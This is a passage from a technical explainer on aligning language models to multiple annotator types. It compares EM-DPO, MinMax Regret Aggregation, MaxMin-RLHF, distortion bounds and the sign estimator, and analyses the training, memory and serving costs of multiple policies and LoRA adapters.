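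Regret can be negative because $\pi_k$ maximizes reward minus the KL penalty, so a policy that moves further from the reference may give type $k$ more reward than $\pi_k$ does. The objective sets negative regrets to zero.

The formula assumes that EM-DPO has found the right types and trained the best policy for each. If EM-DPO has merged two types, the calculation omits their separate regrets. The formula also applies policy $k$'s implicit reward to answers written by another policy, and in the earlier experiments, implicit rewards were less reliable than explicit ones on unfamiliar wording.

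Both fairness rules can be used with either route. A developer with K reward heads can minimize the largest regret after training a policy for each type to supply the first term of the regret. A developer with K policies can use their implicit rewards to maximize the smallest improvement over the reference.

### Three ways to minimize the largest regret

Chidambaram and colleagues call their second stage MinMax Regret Aggregation (MMRA) and describe three versions. The full version trains a new policy as follows.

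1. Each type's policy generates answers, and the developer averages their log-ratios to get the fixed first term of the regret.
2. The shared policy, which starts as a copy of the reference policy, generates answers of its own. Scoring them with the K policies and the reference gives the current regrets.
3. The algorithm increases the weights of the types with the largest regrets.
4. A gradient step reduces the weighted regret plus the KL penalty. Steps 2 to 4 then repeat.

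This version is close to the reward-mixture route. With fixed weights $w_k$ and positive regrets, step 4 maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_k w_k\, \beta \log \frac{\pi_k}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

which is reinforcement learning against a weighted sum of K rewards. Its optimum is the reward-averaging policy from the previous section. The policy has to generate text throughout training, with all K policies available to score it, so Chidambaram and colleagues use a cheaper approximation in practice.

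The lightweight version, MMRA-LW, reuses the original comparisons. It gives annotator $i$ the weight $\sum_k w_k \gamma_{ik}$, trains the shared policy on a few batches with weighted DPO, and then computes the regrets on newly generated answers. Types with larger regrets get more weight in the next round.

The type weights start equal. Each annotator's responsibilities add up to 1, so every annotator starts with weight $1/K$ and the first round is plain DPO. Any fairness has to come from later changes in the weights, and the published settings (a step size of 0.01 and 20 rounds) allow only small changes. If one type's regret exceeded another's by 2 in every round, standard multiplicative updates would make its final weight only about 1.5 times as large. The pseudocode, read literally, computes each round's weights from the latest regrets alone, which would limit the ratio to 1.02 in this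 example.

MMRA-LW also solves a different problem from the one the full version solves. Weighted DPO still fits one implicit reward to several types, so it ranks answers by a weighted form of the Borda count. The weights can favor a neglected type, but they don't make the result the policy that minimizes the largest regret across types.

The third version, MMRA-AE, trains nothing new. It draws one of the K policies at random for each answer and optimizes only the probabilities. This is probability averaging, so the regrets are linear in the weights:

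$$R_k(\pi_w) = \sum_{j} w_j\, R_k(\pi_j).$$

The developer first computes each cross-regret $R_k(\pi_j)$, the regret of type $k$ under the policy for type $j$. The problem is then a zero-sum game in which one player chooses probabilities over policies to minimize the regret, and an opponent chooses the type whose regret counts. The opponent can also choose an imaginary type whose regret is always zero, which accounts for the positive part in the objective.

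Chidambaram and colleagues solve the game with optimistic Hedge, an algorithm in which both players repeatedly shift probability toward the choices that are doing well. After $T$ rounds, the error in the average weights is of order $\log K \log T / T$, so doubling the number of rounds roughly halves it.

### A game with two types

Suppose type A loses 2 units of reward under policy B, and type B loses 6 under policy A. Neither loses anything under its own policy. If the mixture uses policy A with probability $w$, the regrets are

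$$R_A = 2(1-w), \qquad R_B = 6w.$$

Equal weights would give regrets of 1 and 3. The larger regret is minimized when the two are equal, which happens at $w = 0.25$. The mixture then uses policy A for 25% of answers and policy B for 75%, and both types have a regret of 1.5.

A trained policy could do better than the mixture if a good compromise exists. If each type lost only 0.5 on some answer, always writing that answer would reduce the largest regret to 0.5. The mixture can't do this unless one of the existing policies already writes that answer. The mixture is also fair only on average, since a type A user loses 2 on three answers out of four and nothing on the fourth.

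Type B gets most of the answers because it has more to lose, so annotators could gain by exaggerating. If type B's annotators chose more consistently than their real preferences warrant, and this raised the type's estimated loss from 6 to 12, policy B's probability would rise from 75% to 86%. Chidambaram and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that their method assumes honest annotators. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies rules that give people no reason to misreport their preferences. Its main example is random dictatorship, which follows the preferences of one person drawn at random. Drawing a policy in proportion to each type's share is similar, and exaggerating how strongly one cares doesn't change those shares.

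### Results for regret

The 2024 paper tested the mixture method on a simple simulation with three responses and three types of users, each type wanting a different response. The types made up 53.5%, 33.5% and 13% of users, and EM-DPO recovered these shares. Plain DPO served only the largest type, while the mixture used nearly equal weights and gave all three types the same regret.

Equalizing regret across types lowered the average user's reward. A type's favorite response was worth about 15 units on average and the others nothing. Ignoring noise, always giving the majority's favorite yields about 8 units for the average user, while choosing the three responses equally often yields 5.

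In the later experiments, Chidambaram and colleagues used Mistral 7B and the two data sets described earlier to compare MMRA with single DPO and with sampling uniformly from the EM-DPO policies. The settings they published are for the lightweight version. The table gives the largest regret of any group, so lower is better.

| Method | GlobalOpinionQA | MPI |
|---|---|---|
| MMRA | 1.73 | 3.44 |
| Single DPO | 3.18 | 4.14 |
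| Uniform sampling | 3.54 | 6.26 |

Compared with single DPO, MMRA reduced the largest regret by 46% on GlobalOpinionQA and by 17% on MPI. The smaller gain on MPI is unsurprising because personalities P1 and P2 have exactly opposite rewards, so lowering the regret of one raises the regret of the other by the same amount. Single DPO had learned little about either personality and was already roughly midway between them.

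It is less clear how much of the gain comes from reweighting, because the weights can change only slightly at the published step size. The training settings also differ, with a batch size of 32 for MMRA and 4 for EM-DPO. Running MMRA-LW with the type weights held equal would show how much reweighting contributes.

Uniform sampling did worse than single DPO on both data sets, so K specialized policies don't produce a fair shared policy by themselves.

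### Win rates for MaxMin-RLHF

Chakraborty and colleagues evaluated MaxMin-RLHF in 2024 on the three pairs of simulated groups described earlier. GPT-4 compared each trained model's answers to 50 prompts with those of the original Tulu2-7B, judging by each group's preferences. Each baseline used a single reward model trained on a different ratio of the two groups, with the first group in each pair as the majority. The table gives win rates in percent.

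| Method | Elementary | PhD level | Concise | Informative | Friendly | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5 | 60.0 | 54.5 | 56.0 | 57.8 | 55.6 |
| Single reward, 1:1 | 56.0 | 52.0 | 53.7 | 54.0 | 55.9 | 52.6 |
| Single reward, 2:1 | 57.8 | 44.0 | 55.6 | 51.7 | 55.6 | 48.9 |
| Single reward, 6:1 | 54.8 | 48.0 | 52.1 | 49.4 | 58.1 | 46.7 |
| Single reward, 10:1 | 55.1 | 45.1 | 54.0 | 46.0 | 56.0 | 45.0 |

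With a 10:1 ratio, the single-reward models lost to the original model on the minority's preferences in all three pairs, while MaxMin-RLHF beat it for every group. But MaxMin-RLHF's reward models were trained on a balanced population, so the 1:1 baseline is the fairest comparison. The average win rate across the six groups is 56.9% for MaxMin-RLHF and 54.0% for the 1:1 baseline. With 50 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so this difference could easily be chance.

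Mukherjee and colleagues repeated the film-review experiment with different group sizes. MaxMin-RLHF served the two groups comparably only when the minority's share was about 20% or more. Below that, the minority's reward model had too little data, and maximizing the lowest reward can't help a type whose reward is poorly estimated.

Their remedy, SharedRep-RLHF, learns a shared feature map from all groups, much as Park and colleagues do for individual annotators. It improved win rates by up to 20% over MaxMin-RLHF. They also found that identifying the worst-off group takes much more data when groups are similar. The extra data needed is of order $1/\Delta^4$, where $\Delta$ is the smallest gap between the groups' entropies, so halving the gap multiplies the extra data by about 16.

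The results for MMRA and MaxMin-RLHF can't show which method is fairer because they come from different base models, data sets and groups. A win rate counts how often a model beats its starting point, while regret measures how far a policy falls short of a type's own policy. A model could win 60% of comparisons for a type and still leave it with a large regret. Comparing the methods properly would require training both on the same simulated types and reporting every type's true reward and regret.

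### Aiming for the highest average

Both fairness rules ignore the size of each type. If type B makes up 1% of users in the two-type game, always using policy A gives an average regret of 0.06, while the min-max mixture gives 1.5. A developer who cares most about total benefit would maximize the average reward, weighting each type by its share of users. Adding a constant to one type's rewards changes every policy's average by the same amount, so this method, like regret, requires the types' rewards to share a unit but not a zero point.

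Standard training without types doesn't reliably achieve this aim. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (NeurIPS 2025) measures how far it can fall short. The paper gives each person a utility between 0 and 1 for every answer and assumes that they choose $x$ over $y$ with probability $\sigma(s(u(x)-u(y)))$, where a larger $s$ means more consistent choices. A method's distortion is the highest average utility any policy could achieve divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case over populations, so the best possible distortion is 1.

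Some distortion is unavoidable when each person makes only one comparison. Suppose $s = 5$ and about 20% of people get a utility of 1 from answer A and 0 from every other answer. The remaining 80% get 0 from A and 0.1 from each of the others. A then wins half of its comparisons, as does every other answer, so the data can't single it out. Yet A's average utility is 0.20, compared with 0.08 for the others. In general, no method can guarantee a distortion below

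$$\frac{s}{2} \cdot \frac{1+e^{-s}}{1-e^{-s}},$$

which is about 2.5 at $s = 5$.

Nash learning from human feedback reaches this limit. It looks for a policy that no other allowed policy would beat in more than half of comparisons, so the policy it finds at least ties with the one that has the highest average utility. The sigmoid is close enough to a straight line that a tie in comparisons limits the gap in average utility.

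The guarantees for RLHF and DPO are weaker. Without a KL constraint, their worst-case distortion is above the limit and can be as high as its square, or about 6.4 at $s = 5$. With the constraint, it can grow exponentially in $s$ when most comparisons involve an answer that the reference policy rarely writes. The single reward then fits those comparisons well but is inaccurate for the answers the policy has to choose between. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out that policy optimization can magnify small errors in an aggregated reward. With $\beta = 0.1$, an error of 0.2 in the reward margin between two answers changes their odds by a factor of about 7.

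The lower bound for all methods applies only when each person makes one comparison. When several comparisons are linked to the same person, EM-DPO and K reward models can both use the pattern in that person's choices, so they might do better.

*The Sign Estimator* explains why the standard loss does not recover people's average preferences. When rewards are linear and feature differences are normally distributed, the loss recovers an average weighted by the variance of each person's choices. People who are nearly certain therefore receive little weight. On a given pair, someone with a margin of 1 has about 11 times the choice variance of someone with a margin of 4.

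The proposed remedy, the sign estimator, keeps a single reward but changes the loss. It finds the reward that agrees with as many recorded choices as possible, regardless of the size of the margins. If people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average, the answer that wins most comparisons also has the higher average utility, so the estimator ranks answers correctly. Symmetry fails in the earlier example, where 70% of people slightly prefer review A and 30% strongly prefer B, and the sign estimator would make the same mistake there as standard training.

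The 2025 experiments used language models to simulate 200 people, based on long interviews with real people, and did not assume symmetry. The angle between the estimated and true average preferences was 63° with the standard loss and 41° with the sign estimator. The sign estimator also reduced the share of answer pairs ranked incorrectly from roughly 13% to under 8%.

The experiments also included the hard-assignment EM algorithm from MaxMin-RLHF. Two reward models did better than one, but three or five did worse than two, and the sign estimator beat them all without using annotator identifiers. The version of *The Sign Estimator* published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026 reports that the estimator also predicted preferences in real human-feedback data more accurately than several methods that model groups explicitly. A developer who only wants a high average may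 therefore do better without types. Both fairness rules still need types, because a developer can't tell from an estimate of the average which type the policy serves badly.

Brodkey and colleagues extend Nash learning to protect groups as well as the average, provided the developer can observe group membership both during training and in deployment. Their algorithm gives every group the optimal distortion guarantee simultaneously, even when groups overlap. In a test with human ratings of four coffees, the mean distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, versus 1.28 under ordinary Nash learning. That group received about 93% of the utility of its best fixed choice instead of 78%. When the observable information is unrelated to people's tastes, the algorithm can't improve on the worst-case guarantee of ordinary Nash learning.

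## The cost of training, storing and serving

Chidambaram and colleagues proposed EM-DPO partly to avoid the expense of reinforcement learning with many reward models. How much a developer saves depends on how they build the reward models and whether they later merge the K policies into one.

### Counting the training work

A forward pass, which runs one answer through a model once, is a convenient unit of computation. Training on an answer takes about three units, one for the forward pass and about two for the backward pass that computes the gradients.

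In each round of EM-DPO, the expectation step runs both answers of every comparison through K policies, which takes 2K passes. The maximization step trains the K policies on both answers, which takes another 6K. The reference policy never changes, so the developer can score each answer under it once and store the result. With four annotator types and five rounds, the total is 162 passes per comparison. Plain DPO needs 8 for one epoch, so EM-DPO needs about 20 times as many.

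The developer can skip annotators whose responsibility for a policy is negligible, such as 0.0005, because training on them changes the policy very little. If every annotator clearly belongs to one type, this reduces the total to 72.

Training four complete reward models takes about as much compute as training four policies, or 160 passes per comparison. Training reward heads on a frozen trunk takes far less, because the trunk processes each answer only once. The developer stores the features, which take up less than 1 GB for 48,000 comparisons. Each EM round then refits only a few small logistic regressions, so the total stays at about 2 passes per comparison regardless of the number of types and rounds.

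The reward-mixture route then needs reinforcement learning. PPO uses a critic, a second network that predicts the reward, to judge whether an answer did better than expected. The policy first writes each answer. The policy, the reference policy, the reward trunk and the critic then each process the finished answer. Finally, PPO trains the policy and the critic on it, often several times. With four repetitions, the setting *MPO* used for MaxMin-RLHF, this takes about 29 passes per answer. With four complete reward models and one shared policy, all four reward models score each answer, which brings the total to 32 passes.

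The table gives the total per comparison for four types, if the developer generates one new answer for each comparison in the data set.

| Method | Four policies | One shared policy |
|---|---|---|
| EM-DPO | 162 | 162, plus merging |
| Four complete reward models, then PPO | 276 | 192 |
| Four heads on a frozen trunk, then PPO | 118 | 31 |

By this count, EM-DPO takes less computation than training complete reward models but more than training heads on a frozen trunk. This order could change if reinforcement learning needs many more answers than there are comparisons. *MPO* objects that MaxMin-RLHF requires multiple runs of RLHF, but Chakraborty and colleagues train their shared policy in a single run.

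Counting arithmetic operations also understates generation time, because a model writes one token at a time. *Punica* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2023) measured 13 to 34 milliseconds per token for a batch of 32 answers, depending on their length. At those speeds, one GPU would need 1.4 to 3.5 hours to write 48,000 answers of 250 tokens each. DPO avoids this delay, a practical advantage noted in *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization* (2024).

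Reinforcement learning is also expensive to tune. *MPO* tried only two values of $\beta$ in its main experiment because each required new reinforcement-learning runs.

### Memory during training

Mistral 7B, for example, has about 7.25 billion parameters, which take up 14.5 GB in 16-bit precision. Training all of them takes much more memory, because the GPUs also hold gradients and the optimizer's running averages. With Adam, a common optimizer, the usual total is about 16 bytes per parameter, or 116 GB.

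*A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports that DPO needs fewer resources to train because it uses only two models. By the count above, the policy and the reference policy need about 131 GB, or 116 GB if the developer has stored the reference scores. PPO trains a policy and a critic while also holding the reference policy and the reward model in memory, which takes about 261 GB if all four are 7B models. These figures exclude the intermediate results that training also keeps in memory.

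Chidambaram and colleagues note that EM-DPO's memory requirement grows in proportion to the number of annotator types. This applies to storage, but not necessarily to GPU memory. If the policies share no parameters, the developer can train them one after another and keep the others on disk. The full version of the merging algorithm is the exception, since it needs all the policies at every step.

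Adapters reduce the memory needed for both routes. The base model stays frozen, so training needs gradients and running averages only for the adapter. The base model also serves as the reference policy when the adapter is switched off. *MPO* trained its models with adapters and 4-bit base weights on 40 GB GPUs.

### Reported running times

Chidambaram and colleagues ran their experiments on eight H100 GPUs and report that "1 run of DPO" took about 15 minutes on average. They don't explain whether a run trains one policy or all four. If it trains one, five rounds with four types take 20 runs, which is 5 hours or 40 GPU-hours. If it trains all four, the five rounds take 75 minutes, or 10 GPU-hours. Either total may leave out the expectation step.

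The batch size allows a rough check of the training time. With four comparisons per batch, one pass through the 48,000 comparisons takes 12,000 updates. Training one policy in 15 minutes would require 13 updates per second, and training four in turn in the same time would require 53, which is implausibly fast for a 7B model. The shorter estimate is realistic only if the policies trained in parallel or each GPU had its own batch of four.

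Merging took about an hour for the first round of generation and scoring, then 15 minutes for each iteration. With the published 20 iterations, the total is 6 hours, or 48 GPU-hours, which is longer than EM took under either reading. Merging also requires text generation, which EM avoids. If each policy first answers all 3,072 prompts, and the shared policy then answers them in every iteration, the total is about 74,000 answers. A developer who wants one policy therefore loses much of the practical advantage of training without generation.

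No comparable running time exists for the reward-mixture approach. *MPO* reports using significantly less computation than MaxMin-RLHF but gives no GPU-hours. The closest figure comes from *MiCRo*, which reports at most 16 GPU-hours for the reward heads and router only.

### What the developer has to store

Four full policies take up 58 GB. An adapter is much smaller because it stores each change to a weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices:

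$$W' = W + AB, \qquad A \in \mathbb{R}^{h \times r}, \quad B \in \mathbb{R}^{r \times d}.$$

A rank-$r$ change to an $h \times d$ matrix takes $r(h+d)$ numbers instead of $hd$. Each of Mistral 7B's 32 layers has seven such matrices, whose values of $h+d$ add up to 81,920. A rank-16 adapter on all of them therefore has about 42 million parameters and takes up 84 MB.

| Component | Size of one | Size for four types | Use after training |
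|---|---|---|---|
| Full policy | 14.5 GB | 58 GB | Generates answers |
| Rank-16 adapter | 84 MB | 336 MB | Generates answers, together with the 14.5 GB base model |
| Reward head with 4,096 weights | 8 KB | 32 KB | Scores new answers, together with its trunk |
| Reference policy | 14.5 GB | 14.5 GB | Assigns new users by log-ratio |
| Critic, gradients and optimizer state | Over 100 GB for full training | Reusable for each type | None |

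A reward head takes up only 8 KB, but it doesn't work without its trunk, which can be as large as the policy. The developer can delete both after reinforcement learning, unless they want to infer new users' types, rank several candidate answers or retrain the policy later. If the developer wants one shared policy, either method produces a single 14.5 GB model.

Grouping users into types also keeps adapter storage independent of the number of users. *Does Every User Need a Private Lora?* (Sui, Malla and colleagues, 2026) compares its method with private adapters of 4.19 million parameters per user. In 16-bit precision, each adapter takes up about 8.4 MB, so a million users would need 8.4 TB. With four types, they would share four adapters, and the developer would store only each user's type or weights over the types.

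### Serving several policies

Serving several full policies takes more GPU time than serving one because requests to different policies can't share a batch. A GPU generating text spends much of its time reading model weights from memory, and it can use each read for many answers at once. Chen and colleagues found that, for short texts, increasing the batch from 1 answer to 32 raised the time per token only from 11 to 13 milliseconds. If 32 users are divided equally among four full policies on one GPU, the GPU must run four batches of 8 in turn. At these speeds, producing the next token for everyone takes at least 44 milliseconds instead of 13.

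Giving each policy its own GPU avoids the wait, but the GPU for a rare annotator type would be idle most of the time. The open-source serving project vLLM (2026) gives the example of five customers who each use 10% of a GPU and could share one by using adapters.

Adapters avoid the split because the output of each adapted layer is $xW + xAB$. The product $xW$, which takes most of the computation, uses the same weights for everyone, so the GPU can compute it for the whole batch. It then computes each user's $xAB$ separately and adds it. Sheng, Cao and colleagues (2023) built *S-LoRA*, a system that works this way. It keeps all the adapters in main memory and copies only those in use to the GPU.

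The S-LoRA paper compares S-LoRA with running a separate copy of the model for each adapter on a single 80 GB A100 GPU. The table shows requests completed per second.

| Base model | Number of adapters | One shared base model | Separate copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 5 | 8.05 | 2.04 |
| Llama-7B | 2,000 | 7.61 | Out of memory |
| Llama-13B | 2 | 4.49 | 3.83 |

Sharing one base model among five adapters made serving about four times as fast. With two adapters, serving was only 17% faster, though that test used a larger model. Serving speed differs little between 5 and 2,000 adapters because the overhead depends on how many adapters the current batch uses.

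Chen and colleagues report a larger gain for Punica, which has 12 times the throughput of existing systems and adds 2 milliseconds of delay per token. The throughput figure comes from a cluster serving many customers' adapters. With four annotator types, many users in a batch already share a policy, so the results for five adapters are a better guide.

Song and colleagues count loading and merging an adapter as overhead on every query in adapter-based personalization. Neither S-LoRA nor Punica needs to merge adapters, and Chen and colleagues estimate that loading one takes about 2 milliseconds. Merging still makes sense for a developer who serves only one adapted policy, since Sheng and colleagues found it faster with a single adapter. With more than two, it was slower because of the time spent switching between them.

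This kind of serving is now a standard feature. According to vLLM's *LoRA Adapters*, each request can specify its own adapter, and the server runs requests for different adapters in parallel, up to a limit the developer sets. Version 0.15.0 extended this to mixture-of-experts models such as GPT-OSS and DeepSeek, which use only part of their network for each token. *Compress then Serve* (2024) compressed more than 1,000 adapters and kept 80% of the base model's throughput. Systems for thousands of adapters matter more for personalizing to individuals than for serving a handful of annotator types, which doesn't require compression.

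### Drawing one policy or mixing at every token

A user whose type is uncertain, or who falls between types, needs a combination of policies. If the developer picks one policy at random for each answer, generating the answer takes the same compute as using a single policy. The other policies have to be available but don't have to run.

*MPO* multiplies the policies' probabilities at every token, so all K policies must process every token. Four policies therefore need four times as much computation as one. Each policy also needs its own cache of earlier tokens, because its weights produce different intermediate results. In Mistral 7B, a 2,000-token conversation takes about 0.26 GB of cache, so four policies need just over 1 GB per user.

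With adapters, the GPU can process the four versions of an answer as one batch, which adds little delay when traffic is low. On a busy server, each user takes up four places in the batch, so the same GPU serves about a quarter as many people. vLLM currently accepts only one adapter per prompt, so the developer would also have to write code to combine the four sets of probabilities.

*MPO* acknowledges the extra memory, but its claim of less computation concerns training. By the earlier count for heads on one trunk, training a shared policy with PPO on 48,000 answers takes about 1.4 million forward passes. Mixing four policies adds three passes to every answer users receive. After about 460,000 answers, these extra passes exceed the computation needed to train the shared policy. A popular product would reach that number quickly, so token-level mixing is better for experiments and for services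 with few users.

Averaging the policies' parameters takes even less compute, because it gives a single model without further training. *MPO* tested this method, known as rewarded soups, with equal weights on its three objectives. At $\beta = 0.5$, the lowest win rate across the objectives was 50.0% for the averaged model and 53.1% for token-level mixing. At $\beta = 0.1$, the figures were 44.8% and 46.3%. The averaged model performed only slightly worse and takes a third as much compute to run, but averaging parameters does not in general reproduce the product of the policies.

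### Whether adapters lose quality

These savings are worthwhile only if a policy with an adapter performs about as well as a fully trained one. Sheng and colleagues wrote in 2023 that adapters can perform on par with full fine-tuning, but they cite evidence from 2021, before DPO existed. No published experiment appears to compare adapters with full fine-tuning within EM-DPO.

A rank-16 adapter probably has enough parameters. Each choice between two answers provides at most one bit about the annotator's taste, so 48,000 comparisons provide at most 48,000 bits, and the adapter has 42 million parameters. It could still do worse if the best policy requires changes that low-rank matrices can't express, or if the developer uses a learning rate meant for full training.

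Recent work suggests that adapters trained separately for individual users learn much of the same thing. Sui and colleagues trained one adapter per user and identified 32 directions shared by one group of users' adapters. These were 0.8% of the possible directions but accounted for 54% to 68% of the changes in other users' adapters, measured by squared size. Directions learned from random partitions of the same size accounted for 14 to 21 percentage points less, which is still substantial, so some of the overlap probably comes from the task rather than from users' tastes.

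LINEUP trains one set of adapter components for everyone and fits only eight numbers to each new user. In the study that introduced it, LINEUP did better than private adapters on all 12 measures across six personalization tasks. The tasks used people's past writing and ratings, not comparisons between answers, and the study didn't include full fine-tuning for each user. Still, the result makes it doubtful that giving each annotator type billions of separate parameters is the best use of limited data.

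EM-DPO could use the same idea by training one adapter on everyone's comparisons and adding a small component for each type. The policies for small types would benefit most, because they could learn what a good answer looks like from other types' comparisons.

### Adding a type, changing the weights or updating the base model

Adding a type changes the responsibilities of existing annotators, because each annotator's responsibilities must add up to 1 across all the types. With EM-DPO, the developer should in principle run EM again for every policy. To save compute, the developer can approximate this by freezing the existing policies and training only the new one, on annotators whose choices the others predict poorly. With reward heads on a frozen trunk, the developer can refit all the heads from the stored features with little compute, but the new head has no effect on users until another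 round of reinforcement learning trains a policy on it.

A mixture that draws one policy per answer also needs new probabilities when the developer adds a type. If the developer has kept the old policies' answers and average log-ratios, only the new policy has to generate text. Going from four types to five requires computing nine new averages, which takes much less compute than training a merged policy again. *MPO* likewise requires optimizing the weights again whenever the developer adds an objective.

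Changing the weights on existing annotator types takes almost no compute when the K policies are still separate. The developer changes K numbers, and the next answer uses them. Unless a single policy was trained to take the weights as an input, the old weights are built into its parameters, and changing them requires a new merging run or more reinforcement learning.

Updating the base model is the change that requires the most compute under EM-DPO. An adapter modifies one particular set of weights, so it won't work properly on a new base model, and the log-ratios must be computed with a new reference policy. But the annotators and their choices haven't changed, so the developer can keep the old responsibilities and skip EM. Training four new policies then takes about 26 forward passes per comparison instead of 162.

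With a mixture of reward models, the reward heads and their trunk don't depend on the policy's base model, so a developer who changes the base model can keep them and repeat only the reinforcement learning. If the new model writes very different answers, the old rewards may be inaccurate for them, and the developer will need new human comparisons. In that case, the old comparisons would also be less useful to EM-DPO.

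Installing a new adapter is easier than testing it. vLLM can replace an adapter under the same name while the server is running, though its documentation warns against enabling this in production outside an isolated, fully trusted environment. Each of the K policies can fail in its own way, so the developer has to test all of them before release.
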